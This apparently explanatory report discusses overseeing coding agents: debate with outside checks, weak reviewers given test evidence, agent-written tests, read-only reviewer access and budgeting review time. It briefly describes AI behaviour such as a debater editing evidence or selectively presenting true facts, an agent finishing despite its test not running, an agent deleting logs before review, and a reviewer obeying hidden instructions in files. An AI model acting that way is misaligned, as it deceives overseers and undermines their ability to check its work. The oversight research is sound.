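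Disputes about an agent's work often depend on a fact the judge can't see, like the hidden coin. Suppose two models debate whether the charity's new button will work on the real site. One says the production database has a "drafts" table, and the other says it doesn't. Both can argue persuasively, and the code doesn't show which is right. A smarter judge with the same transcript couldn't tell either, so somebody has to query the database.

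Debate can still reduce the number of queries. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a judge that can consult an outside source, such as a person's opinion, a sensor or another program's output. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the judge needs only a fixed number of consultations, however long the disputed work is. In the charity's case, the debaters could inspect the whole system and narrow their disagreement to the missing table. The caseworker, or a program acting for her, would then run one query.

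The answer to that query has to come from the system itself, not from a debater's account of it. The system also has to remain stable, because in the proofs the outside source gives either fixed answers or random answers with fixed probabilities. A database that a debater can edit before the judge checks it doesn't meet this condition.

Accurate evidence can still mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that requiring every statement to be true doesn't control which true statements the judge hears. A debater could show ten drafts that survived a restart and leave out the two that were lost. The opponent can correct this only if it can also access the database, so giving only one side access undermines the debate.

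The two models can also work together instead of as opponents. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can verify, which raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. For work on a running system, the most useful product of either method may be a short list of things to look up.

### Changing the evidence instead of the reviewer

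Guo and colleagues tested how much a weak reviewer gains from better evidence. They call a disputed requirement "groundable" if the reviewer can use an independent check to determine whether it holds. Their main set was the 154 runs by GPT-5.4, 101 of which were defective. Each of six models reviewed the same code changes with different sets of evidence. The models ranged from Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to Qwen3, with 235 billion, and GPT-4.1. Each voted five times on every change and could accept it, reject it or answer "uncertain".

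The researchers used 32 of the runs, all from the Django project, to settle the design. Nine of these left out something the task required, and Llama accepted all nine when it saw only the request and the diff. GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of defects from the diff. Adding the agent's full trace didn't solve the problem, since the mid-sized Qwen-2.5 32B still caught only 17% of the omissions.

One of the nine was the guard that was supposed to refuse anything except true or false but let the number 1 through. The agent's trace looked diligent. It had read the right files, written a plausible fix and added a test. But when it tried to run that test, the testing program found no tests to run, and the agent finished anyway. Llama's verdict on this change depended entirely on the form of the evidence:

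- With only the diff, it voted 5–0 to accept.
- With organised notes that nobody had checked, it voted 5–0 to reject. The notes warned that the comparison might behave oddly with 0 and 1. But they also contained warnings about good changes, and with notes like these Llama rejected about 75% of the good changes in the main set.
- With the result of the project's official test, it voted 5–0 to reject. With this kind of evidence it rejected none of the good changes.

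The researchers then fixed the format for each reviewer and tried it on the other 122 runs, of which 90 were defective:

| Reviewer | Defects caught with unchecked notes | Good changes rejected with unchecked notes | Defects caught with official test results | Good changes rejected with official test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
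| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 judged all 122 runs correctly when given the official test results. This is an upper limit on what a reviewer could do, because the same tests defined which changes were correct and the reviewers only had to read the results.

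Some weak models still misread the evidence. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen rejected almost half of the good changes. The researchers later examined 198 mistaken rejections by this model and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, and found that 173 contradicted the evidence they cited, for example by claiming that the tests had failed while quoting the line showing they had passed. When a check gives a clear answer, having a simple program act on it is safer than having a weak model interpret it.

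A reviewer's size didn't predict its performance well. With unchecked notes, the 235-billion-parameter reviewer caught the fewest defects and the 8-billion one caught the most. The six models come from different families and none is recent, so these results are weak evidence of how a larger version of any one model would perform.

### The version without official tests

A reviewer of new work has no official tests, so Guo and colleagues also built a procedure that produces its own evidence:

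1. If the agent changed no code, reject.
2. If an automatic analysis finds an error that the change caused, reject.
3. Otherwise, have a model write a test from the request and the diff. If it fails on the old code for the right reason, run it on the new code, and accept or reject the change by the result.
4. If no usable test results, ask Llama to decide by majority vote, with "uncertain" as an option.

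The procedure caught 76% of the defects in the 121 GPT-5.4 runs it could score, and 80% in a second set of 59 runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it also rejected 66% of the good changes in the first set and 67% in the second.

Most of the false rejections came from the last step, Llama's judgement. In the first set, the earlier steps decided 36 runs and left 85 to Llama, which made 19 of the 21 false rejections. The procedure therefore mainly lacked usable checks, and when it ran out of them, it relied on the kind of judgement that had failed before.

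The generated tests were much better at exposing bad changes than at confirming good ones. Rejecting a change that failed its test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time. About 26% of all the changes in the set were good, so a pass barely raised the chance that a change was good. These percentages are rough because the tests can have decided no more than 22 runs in that set. The imbalance arises because one failure on a fair test is enough to show that something is wrong, but a change can pass and still be wrong in behaviour the test doesn't try.

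The reviewer made little use of tools when it had them. In a small trial, GPT-4.1 could search the code and run commands, but it issued fewer than one command per run on average and reached a decision on only about half of the runs. When it did decide, it was wrong less often than the procedure was on the same sample.

### Who controls the evidence

The official tests were useful partly because the agent hadn't written them. An agent that chooses the demonstration, writes the tests and reports the results can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three without intending to deceive.

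*FeatureArc* (2026) found that an agent's own tests may reveal little about whether its code works. Agents added a series of features to a program, and researchers ran hidden tests after each stage. In 73.8% of stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. If the previous stage had failed, the figure fell to 24.5%. In about a fifth of the failures, the hidden tests couldn't compile with the agent's code, often because a name or an input type didn't match the one used in the tests.

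An agent's tests can also fail to protect working code from later mistakes. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent built a document service that had to tie each "next page" marker to the user who had requested the list. The agent got this right in every run but never tested it. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the markers to the login session instead, all of the agent's tests still passed. A separate verifier caught the fault.

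Having someone else write the tests solves only part of the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests from a specification without seeing any solution. Depending on the model, 30% to 56% of the test sets passed the correct, human-written program. Fable 5's tests passed the correct program most often but caught only 13% of the wrong ones. GLM-5.2's tests caught 84% of the wrong programs but failed the correct one more often than they passed it. Each model's result on wrong programs comes from 20 projects or fewer.

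A test can also pass on correct software but miss faults. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026), the best combination of model and harness wrote a test that passed on the correct software in 82.8% of tasks, but the test also caught every planted fault in only 33.8% of tasks.

Guo and colleagues found that tests worked less well when they were written without sight of the agent's change. The author of a test needs to know what the functions are called and how to run them. Seeing the code could lead the author to copy its mistakes into the tests. The researchers looked for this, but none of their generated tests passed the agent's change while failing the official fix. A sensible precaution is to write down the expected results from the request first, and read the code only to find out how to obtain the actual ones. The charity's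 reviewer would decide that a saved rent of 640 must come back as 640 before looking at what the agent's function returns.

Critics can share blind spots with the agents they review and with each other. Two critics that each miss 20% of faults will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same faults. In the second case, paying for another critic doesn't catch any more faults.

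At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. To check whether this causes problems, Trębacz and colleagues compare the critic's comments on code from Codex and from people. Authors acted on 46% of the comments on Codex's pull requests and 53% of those on people's, which the team considers similar. But when the critic had less time to think, its performance fell faster on Codex's code. Neither comparison can reveal a fault that both writer and critic miss, because the tests used only problems someone had already found. The team also warns that programmers may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

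### Keeping the reviewer from changing the evidence

A reviewer with live access adds risk. It might restart a server to see whether a fault persists and erase the fault by doing so, or repair a missing table and then report that everything works. If the reviewer is a model, it might also follow instructions hidden in the files it is inspecting.

Read-only access prevents most of this. The charity can give the reviewer a database account that can count drafts but can't create or delete them, and let it read the agent's files but not change them. VeriCUA works this way. But a reviewer with read-only access can't press "Save draft" to find out what happens.

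To test the running environment, the reviewer needs a snapshot it can change freely and then throw away. Several reviewers can each have their own copy, so one can restart the server while another fills in forms. The harness should make the snapshot as soon as the agent stops and store it where the agent can't reach it. If the agent makes the snapshot itself, it can tidy up first, perhaps by deleting a log it considers clutter.

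A reviewer's report can still be wrong when the reviewer had the right access. The verifier built by Sanayei and colleagues checks each claim against its source, and a person can do the same on a smaller scale by rerunning one or two of the reviewer's queries.

### Dividing 6,000 minutes

Independent checks take time, so a busy reviewer has to decide where to use them. In an invented example, agents complete 1,000 tasks, 100 of them defective, and the reviewers have 6,000 minutes. Reading a task's files takes 3 minutes and catches 40% of defects, while a live check takes 20 minutes and catches 85%. The initial assumption is that neither method rejects good work.

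| Plan | Calculation | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Live checks on 300 tasks chosen at random | 30 × 0.85 | About 26 |
| Read all 1,000, then live checks on 150 of the remaining 960 at random | 40 + 60 × (150/960) × 0.85 | About 48 |
| Read all 1,000, then live checks on 150 tasks that contain half of the remaining defects | 40 + 30 × 0.85 | About 66 |

Using the more accurate method for every task gives the worst result, because the reviewers run out of time with 700 tasks unreviewed. Reading is less accurate but lets them cover every task. With these review times, reading everything first is worthwhile if it catches more than about 15% of the defects.

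The third plan works only if the 150 tasks the reviewers choose are about three times as likely to contain a defect as the average remaining task. The reviewers might pick tasks where reading left a question they could settle only in the running system, such as whether a table exists. If they use 30 of the 150 live checks on random tasks outside the chosen group, they should expect to find only about one defect, so they would need several rounds of work to learn much about whether they chose well.

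The calculation also assumes that live checks catch the defects that reading missed at the same rate as any others. The true rate could be lower, because subtle faults may escape both methods, or higher, because a fault that is invisible in the code may be obvious on the screen. If live checks catch only 60% of what reading missed, the third plan finds 58 defects instead of 66. If they catch 95%, it finds about 69.

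False alarms could disrupt the plan more than either of these. If reading wrongly flags one good task in ten, it produces 90 false alarms alongside the 40 real defects. Checking all 130 live would take 2,600 of the remaining 3,000 minutes, leaving time for only 20 other checks. At the error rate of the procedure that rejected two-thirds of good changes, reading would flag about 600 good tasks, too many to check live in the time left.

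The table also gives every defect equal weight. The charity would probably rather miss several misspelled labels than one form that shows applicants each other's answers, so it may want a live check on every task that touches private data, even if reading the files revealed no defects.

### Whether better models could manage by reading alone

Live checks take a lot of resources, and models are getting better at reading code. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give the best evidence that a model can often judge fixes correctly by reading alone. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether agents' fixes would get the same test results as the official fixes, without letting it run the projects' code. On 200 fixes, half of them correct, it was right 93% of the time when it had to state its assumptions and trace each test through the code, and 87% when it could reason as it liked.

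In one example, two fixes were supposed to print a year as two digits. One used Python's built-in `format` function, which would have worked. But the file where the fix belonged had its own `format` function, which expected a date and would crash when given a number. A casual reader would assume the two fixes did the same thing. The more careful method made the model look up which function the code would actually use.

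Judging work by reading files may already be good enough for training. *Dockerless* (2026) describes a verifier that explores a repository without running it, and uses its verdicts to train coding agents. These agents performed about as well as agents trained the usual way, with test environments. Scattered mistakes matter less in training than when a charity is deciding whether to publish a particular form, although an agent may learn to exploit mistakes that follow a pattern.

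These results support reading as a first step, and suggest that the 40% in the example above could rise a good deal. But Ugare and Chandra's model had access to the official fix and the new tests, and a reviewer of new work usually has neither. The study also took its correct answers from tests run in a standard environment, so it couldn't count faults that appear only on a real server.

Some of the remaining errors came from missing information. When the source code of an outside library wasn't available, the model used a function's name to guess what the function did. A stronger model might guess better, because libraries tend to follow conventions. Those conventions wouldn't help it determine whether the charity's database has a "drafts" table, because the files may be the same whether or not the table exists.

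A better reader can still make live checks take less effort by recognising which fact is missing and asking for it. Better reading also leaves fewer defects for live checks to find. If reading caught 70 of the 100 defects instead of 40, and the reviewers again aimed their 150 live checks at half of the rest, those checks would catch about 13 defects instead of 26. A larger share of those 13 would be faults that no reader could have found in the files.
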